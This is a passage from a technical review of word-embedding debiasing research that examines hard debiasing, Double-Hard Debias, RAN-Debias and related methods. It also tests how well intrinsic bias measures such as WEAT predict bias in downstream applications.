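In the religion row, the share of associated pairs inside the band rose from about 20 of 55 to about 35 of 55, so stereotype words now fall inside it slightly more often than words like "tomato" and "clock". Equalising can produce such a rise without weakening any stereotype on average, because it replaces the distances of three words with their mean. If an attribute is at 0.70, 1.00 and 1.30 from "jew", "christian" and "muslim", one of the three pairs is inside the band. After equalising, all three are at 1.00 and so inside the band, but the average distance is unchanged. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that the distributions for stereotype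 words were less stretched after debiasing, as expected from averaging.

For gender, the band is so wide that it includes nearly all the neutral words, and the shares for stereotype words barely changed. This is odd because the MAC rose by 0.077 for gender, about as much as for religion (0.075). About half of the gender distances started below the band. If they had all risen by 0.077, many of those just below the band's lower edge of 0.623 should have crossed into it. Most of the increase may have come from pairs already inside the band, or the two studies may not have calculated exactly the same distances.

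The largest change in the race row is for human words, which belong to no stereotype. Their share inside the band fell by 12 percentage points, while the share for associated attributes rose by 5. Debiasing for race therefore seems to have changed the distances to ordinary words like "eat" and "breakfast" more than the distances to stereotype words. Human words could have left the band by moving closer to the race words or by moving beyond 1.108, and the shares don't show which happened.

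The rows cannot be compared with one another because each has its own band. Each share also combines all the protected words in a list, so, like MAC, it does not show the result for any single word.

### Why the associated and different shares match

After debiasing, the associated and different attributes have equal shares, at 63% for religion and 51% for gender. This is expected from the algebra of equalising, whatever happens to the stereotypes.

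If debiasing has neutralised the attribute "greedy", the three words in the equality set "jew", "christian" and "muslim" are all the same distance from it. The pair "jew" and "greedy" counts as associated, and the other two pairs count as different. The same is true of every attribute and every equality set, so each distance appears once among the associated pairs and twice among the different ones. The two groups of distances therefore have the same distribution, and any band contains the same share of each group. For gender, each distance appears once in each group.

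The race lists are an exception because some words belong to several equality sets, and there the two shares are unequal (38% and 36%). Before debiasing, the shares differed by 7 points for religion and 6 for gender. The published figures therefore fit the algebra closely and are good evidence that equalising worked as designed on the gender and religion lists. One could test this directly with the published embeddings, in which "muslim", "christian" and "jew" should all be the same distance from "terrorist".

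The details of the debiasing methods explain much of what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found, although they write that these details "are not important" for their purpose. For gender and religion, the associated and different attributes had to end up at about the same average distance.

### Gender words

For gender, the small differences between associated and different attributes shrank. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that this happened mainly because the two kinds of attributes shifted together. Words such as "she" and "uncle" changed little in how close they were to male jobs compared with female ones.

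The two gaps in an equalised pair are always opposite, so at most seven of the 14 gender words can still lean towards their own stereotype after debiasing. If one word does, its partner leans towards the same jobs by the same amount.

The only word with a major change was "hers", possibly because it is a poor match for "his". "His" corresponds to both "her" and "hers", as in "his job" and "a friend of his", and is much more common than "hers". "His" and "hers" therefore appear in different contexts for grammatical reasons, and equalising averages out those differences along with any stereotype.

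If this explanation is right, "his" should have changed too. For example, if "hers" started at a distance of 0.90 from "doctor" and "his" at 0.60, equalising would put both at about 0.75. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak don't mention a change for "his". Neutralising may have offset the change, or it may have been less obvious in their plots, the only place the article gives its estimates for single words.

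### Religion words

Debiasing for religion brought the average distances for all four kinds of words close to the neutral words' original average. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak single out three protected words. The order of associated and different attributes reversed for "christian" and "jew", but they saw no change in the embedding's bias against "muslim".

"Christian", "jew" and "muslim" form an equality set, so their gaps after debiasing add up to roughly zero and are not independent. If "muslim" is still clearly closer to its own stereotype, at least one of the other two must be closer to another group's stereotype than to its own. The reversals for "christian" and "jew" and the persistent gap for "muslim" can all occur because the words for Muslims' stereotype are closer to this set than the other attributes are.

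The gap for "muslim" did not shrink, which is more surprising. Equalising gives all three words the average of their previous leanings towards the Muslim stereotype. If "muslim" had a gap of 0.30 and the other two words had no leaning towards that stereotype, all three would end up leaning towards it by 0.10, and the gap for "muslim" would have fallen by two thirds.

The gap could appear unchanged for several reasons. "Christian" and "jew" may already have leaned towards "violent" and "terrorist" about as strongly as "muslim", in which case the original embedding did not single out Muslims in this respect. Neutralising may have pushed the other stereotypes further away than the Muslim one, offsetting the averaging. Or the gap may have shrunk too little to see given the wide intervals. These explanations have different implications for whether the original embedding was prejudiced against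 Muslims in particular, and we can't tell from the published plots which is correct.

Most of the other religion words also kept roughly the same differences between the kinds of attributes. This fits the finding that there was little systematic bias before debiasing. If the gaps in a set already average about zero, equalising doesn't have to change that average, although it can still redistribute the gaps among the three words.

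The distances from "quran" to its associated attributes rose above 1. Manzini and colleagues' score would count a rise from 0.95 to 1.05 as an improvement, but the word would have changed from slightly similar to the attributes to slightly opposite to them.

Distances to the human words also changed, although Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that these words did not need debiasing. This side effect is hard to avoid because giving "priest" a new vector changes its distance to every word in the vocabulary. Equalising makes "priest", "rabbi" and "imam" equally close to "sleep" and "talk", which removes any differences between them that were unrelated to prejudice.

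### Race words

For race, the associated and different attributes also ended up at about the same average distance. Most protected words roughly kept their earlier pattern, but "asian" and "asia" ended up much closer to the stereotypes of other groups than to their own. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say these two words are the main reason the averages converged.

An invented example shows how one word can have this effect. Suppose that "black", "white" and "asian" are each a distance of 0.85 from the stereotypes of Black and white people and 1.00 from the stereotype of Asian people.

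| Protected word | Distance to associated attributes | Distance to different attributes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.85 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| white | 0.85 | 0.92 | +0.07 |
| asian | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

The average gap is about −0.01, but "black" and "white" still lean towards their own stereotypes. The word "asian" is now closer to "criminal" and "redneck" than to "engineer" and "teacher". Someone who ranked words by their similarity to "asian" in this embedding would get new offensive associations instead of the old ones.

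The equality sets may explain why the exceptions were "asian" and "asia". If Manzini's code equalises the overlapping sets in their listed order, as WEFE's version does, the last set decides each word's position and the ten race words end up in four groups:

- "black", "white" and "asian"
- "africa", "europe" and "asia"
- "african" and "caucasian"
- "america" and "china"

Only the first two groups have a word for each race, so only their gaps must nearly cancel. The Asian words in those groups are "Asian" and "asia". "China" has no African counterpart in its group, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak don't list it as an exception. This fits the algebra, although the algebra alone doesn't determine which of a group's three gaps will be negative.

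The repeated words may also affect the shares in the race row. In their June 2023 preprint, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say Manzini's lists have 14 to 18 protected words. The six sets in the race list have 18 entries but only ten different words, because some words repeat; "asian" appears three times and "asia" twice. If Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak counted every entry, these two words account for 5 of the 18 entries instead of 2 of the 10 words.

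### How much the study can establish

The test covers one method applied to one training run. According to the documentation of Manzini's published code, all the debiased versions come from the first of the five Reddit embeddings. A word like "hers" might change less in another run, but the effects that follow from the algebra, such as the equal distances of "muslim" and "christian", would appear in any run with the same sets.

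Manzini and colleagues also published soft-debiased embeddings, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak analysed only the hard-debiased ones. The soft-debiased embeddings would have been a more informative test of the averages, because soft debiasing lacks the equalising step that forces the associated and different attributes together.

The article bases statements such as "did not change much" on comparing intervals in two plots by eye. It sets no threshold for a major change and doesn't calculate an interval for the change in any word's gap. A paired analysis like the one described earlier could have detected much smaller changes.

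Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's conclusions are also in some tension with each other. They find no strong evidence of systematic bias before debiasing, but criticise debiasing for preserving "the structure of bias" for particular words. If the gap for "priest" was uncertain before debiasing and is just as uncertain afterwards, one can't say that debiasing failed to remove a bias, because there may not have been one. The same uncertainty weakens Manzini and colleagues' claim that their method decreased bias.

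The problem doesn't affect claims about the listed words alone, since anyone with the two embeddings can calculate exactly how those words' gaps changed. For claims about a whole stereotype, the evidence that a gap existed before debiasing is stronger for "muslim" than for most other words, because the attributes closest to it tended to come from its own stereotype. However, "conservative" and "liberal" were also among the closest.

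No one appears to have published a replication for single words. The closest comparison is Schlender and Spanakis's study, which also found that effects differed by religion but reported averages for each religion rather than gaps for single words.

### Objections to the approach

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak expected some readers to object that static embeddings are outdated. They reply that they chose WEAT and its relatives because WEAT is the main measure said to have support from psychology and because it has the most developed variants. One variant, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, puts words into template sentences and compares a contextual model's vectors for those sentences.

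Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also point out that the newer tests have not produced clearer answers. They cite *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022), which reviewed bias tests for contextual models and described the reported results as "heterogeneous, inconsistent, and ultimately inconclusive". According to them, the review found that even minor choices or errors in test design could change the scores considerably. They argue that their own method could be extended to contextual models and say that only practical reasons kept them from doing so.

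That is a reasonable defence of the measurement method, but it doesn't extend the findings about debiasing. The matching averages and the reversals for "christian" and "jew" depend on equalising, so a contextual model debiased in another way could behave quite differently.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also argue that texts are a poor record of reality, in answer to the objection that embeddings merely reflect reality and so need no correction. People write about heads more often than kidneys, for example, though nearly everyone has both. They cite research showing that texts also exaggerate how strongly women are concentrated in certain occupations. They accept that an embedding should keep the stereotypes in its source texts when a historian uses it to study past prejudice. For a search engine or recommendation system, they see good reason to reduce these associations, even if no one can remove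 them completely.

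## Stereotypes that remain among the words treated as neutral

Debiasing should also remove gender stereotypes from words like "nurse" and "captain", whose meanings don't specify gender. Hard debiasing can make "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he". But "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so a program could sort jobs by gender stereotype without using any gendered words.

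### Why neutralised words stay together

Let u and v be the vectors of two neutral words, each of length 1, with components u_B and v_B in the bias subspace. Neutralising changes their similarity from u · v to

(u · v − u_B · v_B) / ( √(1 − ‖u_B‖²) × √(1 − ‖v_B‖²) )

Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.50, and that each has a component of 0.2 on the female side of a single gender direction. Neutralising both words lowers their similarity to (0.50 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.48. Suppose also that "captain" has a component of 0.2 on the male side and a similarity of 0.10 to "nurse". Neutralising raises this to (0.10 + 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.15. "Nurse" was 0.40 more similar to "receptionist" than to "captain" before neutralising, and it is still 0.33 more similar afterwards. For most jobs the change would be smaller, since the average gender component of occupations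 in the Google News embedding is only 0.08.

What remains comes from everything else that the contexts of "nurse" and "receptionist" have in common. Some of this is harmless, because both words name jobs. Some of it may be stereotype, for instance if people tend to call both nurses and receptionists "caring" or "cheerful". Bolukbasi and colleagues called the problem indirect bias and proposed to measure it as the share of a similarity that neutralising takes away:

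β(u, v) = (u · v − similarity after neutralising) / (u · v)

For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example, β is about 0.04. A weakness of the formula is that it counts as bias only what neutralising can remove, so β is zero for any two neutralised words, however strongly a stereotype still connects them.

### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for remaining stereotypes in two debiased embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had published the first, a hard-debiased version of the Google News embedding. Zhao and colleagues had trained the second, GN-GloVe ("gender-neutral GloVe"), from scratch in 2018. The training pushes a list of male words away from a list of female words in the last coordinate of their vectors, and keeps the other coordinates of neutral words at a right angle to the gender direction. Users can then drop the last coordinate.

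Gonen and Goldberg compared each debiased embedding with a version that had not been debiased. They removed inherently gendered words such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 words for the hard-debiased embedding and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured each remaining word's original bias as its component along "he" minus "she" before debiasing.

The clustering test used the k-means algorithm to sort the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters. K-means groups words whose vectors are close together, without using gender labels. The accuracy is the share of words whose cluster matches their original bias, so a random split would score about 50%.

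For the neighbour test, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. They called this count "bias by neighbours" and correlated it with the word's original bias, first for all words and then for a list of professions. Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original leaning of the other 4,000.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
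|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They also repeated three WEAT tests with first names like "Amy" and "Paul", because both debiasing methods handle explicitly gendered words like "girl" well. The tests compared how close female and male names are to words about family and career, arts and mathematics, and arts and science. In that order, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for the hard-debiased embedding and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe.

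All six p-values are below 0.05, but they don't show how much debiasing weakened the associations. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives effect sizes for the same three comparisons in a word2vec embedding. Hard debiasing reduced the effect size for family and career only from 1.89 to 1.80, and for arts and mathematics from 1.82 to 1.57. The effect size for arts and science fell much more, from 1.57 to 0.83.

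Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the two methods mostly hide gender bias instead of removing it. Their results leave little doubt that one can still tell which words leaned male or female before debiasing. It is less certain how much of the remaining bias is stereotype, and how much remains for any particular word.

### What a cluster can show

A clustering accuracy of 92.5% means that 75 of the 1,000 words landed in the wrong cluster, but it does not show which ones. The classifier accuracy and the WEAT results are also aggregates. Bias by neighbours is more useful here because it has a value for each word. Gonen and Goldberg plotted it for a selection of professions.

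However, the correlations that summarise these values can hide large changes. Suppose debiasing raises the share of male-leaning neighbours from 10% to 30% for "nurse", leaves it at 50% for "writer" and lowers it from 90% to 70% for "captain". The neighbourhoods of "nurse" and "captain" are now much more mixed, but the correlation with original bias is unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on how widely the values are spread. We therefore need the counts themselves, and not just the fall in correlation from 0.741 to 0.686, to see how mixed the neighbourhoods became.

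The two debiased embeddings also rank differently on the clustering and classifier tests. Clustering accuracy is lower for GN-GloVe than for the hard-debiased embedding, but classifier accuracy is higher. This can happen because k-means splits words along whatever differences are largest. If common and rare words lay 10 units apart and male and female words only 1 unit apart, k-means would separate common words from rare ones. Its accuracy for gender would be about 50%, although a classifier could still recover every word's gender. Low clustering accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an embedding has lost its stereotypes.

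High accuracy can also arise without stereotyping. The female-leaning words in the clustering test included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sew", while the male-leaning ones included "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery". Many of the male words seem to come from sports reporting, and a good embedding should put "teammates" near "training_camp". *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* similarly objects that one can partly guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning, so it is unclear how dispersed such words should be. For "nurse", one would have to read the list of neighbours and judge which ones its meaning explains.

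### Clusters around three religions

Manzini and colleagues ran a version of the neighbour test on their own Reddit embedding. For each of "jew", "christian" and "muslim", they took the direction from the mean of the three words to that word and measured how far each profession in a list originally leaned along it. They then counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours leaned the same way, and correlated that count with the profession's original lean. They did this for bias subspaces of one, two and three dimensions.

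| Protected word | Original embedding | One dimension removed | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

They concluded that the clusters survive debiasing but that removing a larger subspace weakens them. This is right, up to a point, for "christian" and "muslim". For "jew", removing one dimension made the correlation slightly stronger. An average over the three words would have hidden this, because the average falls from 0.850 to 0.801. Removing a third dimension had almost no effect for any of them. Three words differ from their mean along at most two directions, so the third component probably captures peculiarities of particular sets, such as the one with "synagogue", "church" and "mosque", more than religion itself.

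This study reports clustering results separately for each protected word, which few studies of clustering do. But each correlation still summarises a whole list of professions, so it doesn't show what happened to the neighbours of any one profession.

### Removing one more direction

Wang and colleagues suspected that hard debiasing works badly because word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they added extra copies of sentences containing "boy" to a training text and trained the embedding again. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman".

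Double-Hard Debias therefore removes one additional direction before the gender direction. To find it, the method computes the principal components of the embedding and tests each candidate in turn by removing it, applying hard debiasing and running the clustering test. It selects the component whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy, which was the second one in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec.

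They therefore chose the direction with the same test they then used to show that the method works. The procedure also includes no check that the chosen direction represents frequency. On 500 words of each gender, they reported a clustering accuracy of 55.5% for GloVe and 52.3% for word2vec, close to a random split.

Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, could not reproduce the GloVe figures with the original code. Wang and colleagues had not stated whether they scaled the vectors to length 1 for the test, or which random starting point they used for k-means. Aekula and colleagues tried several options and reported the most favourable result, but their accuracies were still much higher than those Wang and colleagues reported.

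| Words of each gender | Hard debiasing, original study | Hard debiasing, reproduction | Double-Hard, original study | Double-Hard, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.0% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| 500 | 62.1% | 80.2% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 80.2% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The new method still beat hard debiasing by 6 to 10 percentage points in the reproduction, so the extra direction seems to matter for this test. But the absolute figures depend heavily on the settings. Wang and colleagues got 100% for GN-GloVe on 500 words of each gender, compared with Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6%. The most favourable setting in the reproduction left the vectors at their original lengths. A vector's length is related to its word's frequency, so k-means may have partly separated common words from rare ones in that setting.

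On the tests with first names, the extra step in Double-Hard Debias made hardly any difference. In GloVe, the effect size for family and career was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

Wang and colleagues reported only averages, but Aekula and colleagues also reported results for seven individual words. Each figure below is the word's similarity to "he" minus its similarity to "she", so a negative number means the word is closer to "she".

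| Word | Before | After Double-Hard Debias | Change in the size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.121 | 0.033 | −0.088 |
| homemaker | −0.112 | 0.033 | −0.079 |
| president | 0.083 | 0.034 | −0.049 |
| politician | 0.066 | 0.029 | −0.037 |
| programmer | 0.036 | −0.007 | −0.029 |
| doctor | 0.013 | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| worker | −0.007 | 0.023 | +0.016 |

The average size of the difference fell from 0.063 to 0.024, but the difference for "worker" more than tripled. "Nurse" and "homemaker" now lean slightly male. "Nurse" and "president" ended up with almost the same value, so the remaining lean probably reflects a general tendency of "he" to be closer than "she" to words of this kind, rather than a stereotype about either job. Equalising the two pronouns would remove that tendency. Aekula and colleagues present the table as evidence that the method reduces bias, which is fair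 for five of the seven words but doubtful for "doctor", whose value barely changed. The table also doesn't show whether "nurse" is still close to "receptionist".

### Pushing neighbours away

RAN-Debias, which Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, introduced, targets a word's neighbours directly. For each neutral word, it searches for a new vector that minimises

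(1/8) × repulsion + (6/8) × attraction + (1/8) × neutralisation

Repulsion is the word's average absolute similarity to those of its 100 nearest neighbours whose β exceeds 0.05. Attraction measures how far the new vector has turned away from the old one, and neutralisation is the size of the remaining gender component. The large weight on attraction preserves most of the word's meaning.

RAN-Debias uses β to choose which neighbours to push apart, so it shares β's weakness. In the earlier example, β for "nurse" and "receptionist" was about 0.04, so RAN-Debias would not push them apart even if their remaining similarity came entirely from stereotype.

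Kumar and colleagues scored each word by the share of its 100 nearest neighbours with β above a threshold. They combined these shares into a weighted average called GIPE (Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate), which gives more weight to words that are themselves above-threshold neighbours of other words. At a threshold of 0.05, GIPE was 0.038 for the original GloVe embedding, 0.015 after hard debiasing and 0.006 after RAN-Debias. Removing the repulsion term from RAN-Debias raised GIPE to 0.015, so repulsion accounts for the improvement over hard debiasing. GN-GloVe's GIPE was 0.052, higher than the original's.

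The method and the score use the same β and, here, the same threshold, so a large improvement was likely. The starting value is also very low, implying that only about 4 in 100 neighbours count as suspicious even before debiasing. This is partly because the average covers about 275,000 words, most of which have no gender stereotype, and partly because a score based on β misses much of the grouping that Gonen and Goldberg found. Kumar and colleagues did not run the clustering or classifier tests.

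They report results for individual words. For four professions with especially biased neighbourhoods, they list how a neighbour's rank changes. The nearest word has rank 1, so an increase in the number means the neighbour has moved away.

| Word and neighbour | Original GloVe | Hard debiasing | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse – woman | 25 | 144 | 97 |
| nurse – mother | 27 | 71 | 144 |
| nurse – housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 152 |
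| captain – father | 39 | 52 | 326 |
| socialite – actress | 19 | 16 | 120 |
| farmer – man | 51 | 50 | 212 |

Hard debiasing had very uneven effects. It moved "woman" far away from "nurse", but left the distance between "man" and "farmer" unchanged and brought "actress" slightly closer to "socialite". RAN-Debias moved all six neighbours away, though it moved "woman" less far from "nurse" than hard debiasing did.

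Kumar and colleagues classed 16 neighbours of the four professions as suspicious, and all but "housekeeper" are gendered words or names. The list therefore mostly shows how far "nurse" or "farmer" is from words like "mother" and "son", which is again a question about protected words. They also classed "midwife" as a neighbour of "nurse" that has nothing to do with bias. This is defensible because midwives and nurses do related work, but such classifications depend heavily on someone's judgement about each pair.

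### Training against a classifier

Iterative nullspace projection removes many directions instead of one or two. It trains a linear classifier to predict whether words originally leaned male or female, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until the classifier predicts no better than chance.

The stopping rule uses the classifier's accuracy, which is an average over words, so it guarantees nothing about a single word such as "nurse". The rule also covers only linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a flat boundary. If the female-leaning words surrounded the male-leaning ones, a curved boundary could separate them but a flat one could not. Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, so an embedding could satisfy the stopping rule and still fail their test.

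Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding alongside a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each word's gender component from its vector. Training adjusts the vectors to make the adversary's predictions fail. Gonen and Goldberg expected this method to leave similar clusters because it uses the same gender direction, but they did not test it.

*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) found that two aggregate measures of bias fell much further with adversarial debiasing than with removal of the gender direction. Clustering accuracy was 99.4% in the original embeddings, 88.9% after removing the gender direction and 66% after adversarial debiasing. The neighbour correlation was 0.884, 0.693 and 0.431, respectively.

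The experiment is too small to settle the question. Kenna trained the embedding on a single book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which gave 1,312 words. In that text "he" mostly refers to the main character, so a word's "gender bias" may largely reflect whether it occurs in passages about him. Kenna also didn't measure whether the vectors still represented meaning after debiasing, which matters because scrambling the vectors can defeat an adversary and would improve both scores.

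### Moving the protected words instead

In *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) aimed to reduce gender, racial and religious bias at the same time. Their stricter method, HardWEAT, takes a weighted average of the gender, race and religion directions and removes only that average from neutral words. It then places the protected words at equal distances around circles, so that no group is closer than another to any set of attributes. Measured bias fell to zero for gender, race and religion in all three embeddings they tested.

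For neutral words, this method is no better than hard debiasing. Removing a single direction barely changes the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist", as the earlier formula shows. The scores are zero because the protected words have moved.

Their gentler method, SoftWEAT, moves a group's words towards a direction at a right angle to the attributes they are associated with, by an amount the user chooses. To preserve meaning, it moves the closest neighbours of those words by the same amount. If a stereotype word is among these neighbours, it moves with the group and the association remains.

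A bigger shift doesn't always reduce bias more. In the FastText embedding, the average WEAT effect size for religion was 0.60 before debiasing, 0.21 after 40% of the full shift and 0.42 after the full shift. Popović and colleagues warn that moving "male" away from science words may bring it closer to words like "aggressive". They averaged the effect sizes within gender, race and religion and ran none of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, so we can't tell from their results which words this happened to.

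### Correcting the counts before training

*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* instead changes the statistics that the embedding learns from. Suppose two thirds of the engineers in the text are men, and writers call male engineers "handsome" three times as often as female engineers. If half of the engineers were men, "handsome" would occur with "engineer" less often.

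(1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1) / (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1) = 6/7

as often as it does now. The method, BIRM (Biased Indirect Relationship Modification), makes this correction for every pair that includes a word it should neutralise. Most sentences don't state anyone's gender, so it estimates the gender of a passage from whether the surrounding words usually occur near "he" or "she".

This is the only method here that changes the link between two neutral words based on how that link depends on gender in the text. The study tested it with WEAT on neutral words alone, for example by checking whether stereotypically masculine adjectives are closer to stereotypically masculine professions. Over ten trainings of GloVe, the median effect size fell from 1.14 to 0.81. For adjectives with mathematics and arts, it fell less, from 1.31 to 1.14, and the ranges over the ten trainings overlapped considerably.

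The study compared BIRM with counterfactual data substitution, which swaps words like "he" and "she" in the training text. Swapping overcorrected the direct association of gendered words with mathematics and arts, changing the median effect size from 0.90 to −0.73. But the indirect association between adjectives and the same subjects rose slightly, from 1.31 to 1.38. Debiasing can therefore reverse a stereotype about "she" and "he" while leaving the matching stereotype among neutral words.

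The study reports indirect stereotypes only as group averages, and its scores for single words cover just direct associations with gender. Leaving out the clustering tests is consistent with the study's criticism of them, but it makes BIRM hard to compare with the other methods.

### Combined identities

In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation* (January 2026), Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag extended debiasing to combinations of gender and race. They built a vector for each combination by adding the vectors of a gender word and a race word or joining them end to end, which gave more than 1,600 identities. They then reduced the directions for two traits that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, warmth (from pairs like "genuine" and "fake") and competence (from pairs like "able" and "unable").

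They evaluated the result with two averages. The coherence score is the rank correlation between the identities' similarities to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing. The quality score is the share of analogies that the embedding completes correctly. For the combined identities, coherence was above 0.997 for every embedding and method.

Kocadag and colleagues take this as a sign that debiasing preserved meaning. But it preserved the ranking of social groups by warmth and competence, which is the stereotype they set out to weaken. If an embedding placed one combination of gender and race closest to "friendly" and another closest to "unintelligent", a correlation of 0.998 suggests that the debiased version very probably still does. They acknowledge that hidden structure can persist after debiasing, but report no measure of the remaining bias, either for single identities or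 on average.

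## Whether changes in word distances matter in applications and language models

Gaps matter most directly in programs that compare vectors by distance. Some search systems represent each document as the average of its word vectors and return the documents closest to the query's vector. After successful hard debiasing, searches for "muslim" and "christian" will rank documents made up of neutralised words in the same order. So if the gap for "muslim" is still positive, documents with words like "violent" will tend to rank high in both searches.

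Other systems pass the vectors to a model that learns its own way of using them. A simple classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Let θ be the list of weights and θ_B its part in the bias subspace. Equalised words differ only within that subspace, so the difference between their scores is

θ · (muslim − christian) = θ_B · (muslim_B − christian_B)

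A classifier can learn to score "muslim" as more hateful than "christian" even when the two words are equally close to "terrorist", for example if most of the training texts that mention "muslim" are labelled "hateful". A large difference in distance can also be harmless if the classifier gives no weight to the directions that cause it. For such systems, only experiments can show whether distances predict behaviour.

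### Pronouns and hate speech

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in systems built on static embeddings. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made them more or less biased in two ways. The first method removed sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text to reduce bias, or sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" to increase it. The second moved chosen words closer together or farther apart in the finished embedding. They then trained a new system on each version.

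The first task was to identify the person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the system should link "she" to the farmer, even though nurses are stereotypically women. Bias was the difference in performance between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. The second task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For this task, bias was the difference between target groups in precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) or recall (the share of hate speech that the system finds).

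Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the pronoun task for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. For English hate speech, they found no overall relationship. WEAT's correlation with recall was moderate and positive when they moved the finished vectors, but moderate and negative when they changed the training text, and the two cancelled out in the combined data. In Spanish, the only positive correlation was for hate speech against migrants under one narrow set of conditions, and they thought it was probably noise. They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

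This is good evidence against relying on WEAT alone, but weaker evidence about hard debiasing or the gaps of single words. The researchers left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT without affecting the applications. WEAT is also an average, so it can stay the same while "nurse" moves towards "she" and "farmer" moves away from it.

The word lists were also a poor match for the pronoun task. The career list contains words like "salary" and "office" rather than occupations like "nurse" or "farmer", although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered the lists as close a match as possible. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the experiment with words taken from the test sentences, using 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias.

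| Task and word lists | Rank correlation of WEAT with application bias |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, words from the test | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Pronouns, standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, words from the data | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The contrast between the first two rows is less surprising because Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of each set of lists to alter the embeddings. In the first row, they changed the occupations in the test and measured those occupations. In the second row, they mostly changed other words, so the pronoun system's behavior was less likely to change. The result still shows that distances can matter a great deal when an application depends on the words whose distances changed.

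For hate speech, even matched words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech. The pronoun task depends much more directly on how closely a system associates "nurse" with "she". Even there, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Both studies correlate averages over whole word lists. Researchers could test whether the gap for one word matters by comparing the change in the distances from "nurse" to "she" and "he" with the change in errors on sentences about nurses, and repeating this for each occupation.

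### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates UK financial firms, which might use embeddings in customer-service chatbots or document searches. Three of its staff, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), applied hard debiasing to six embeddings in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. Three embeddings were static, and three came from the contextual models BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. The researchers used the WEFE library to debias each embedding for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background in turn.

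Debiasing usually weakened the stereotypes that WEAT had found, but the association between age and responsibility grew stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. Direct bias fell almost to zero in most embeddings, as the method guarantees. But a classifier could still predict the direction of words' original bias with at least 77% accuracy for every embedding and characteristic, much as Gonen and Goldberg had found for gender.

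Dwyer and colleagues also had each embedding complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to health as woman is to …", and counted the answers they judged stereotyped.

| Characteristic | Change in biased analogies | Before → after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | +50 | 28 → 78 |
| Socioeconomic background | +35 | 19 → 54 |
| Ethnicity | +22 | 10 → 32 |
| Region | +9 | 8 → 17 |
| Age | +3 | 7 → 10 |
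| Gender | −1 | 15 → 14 |

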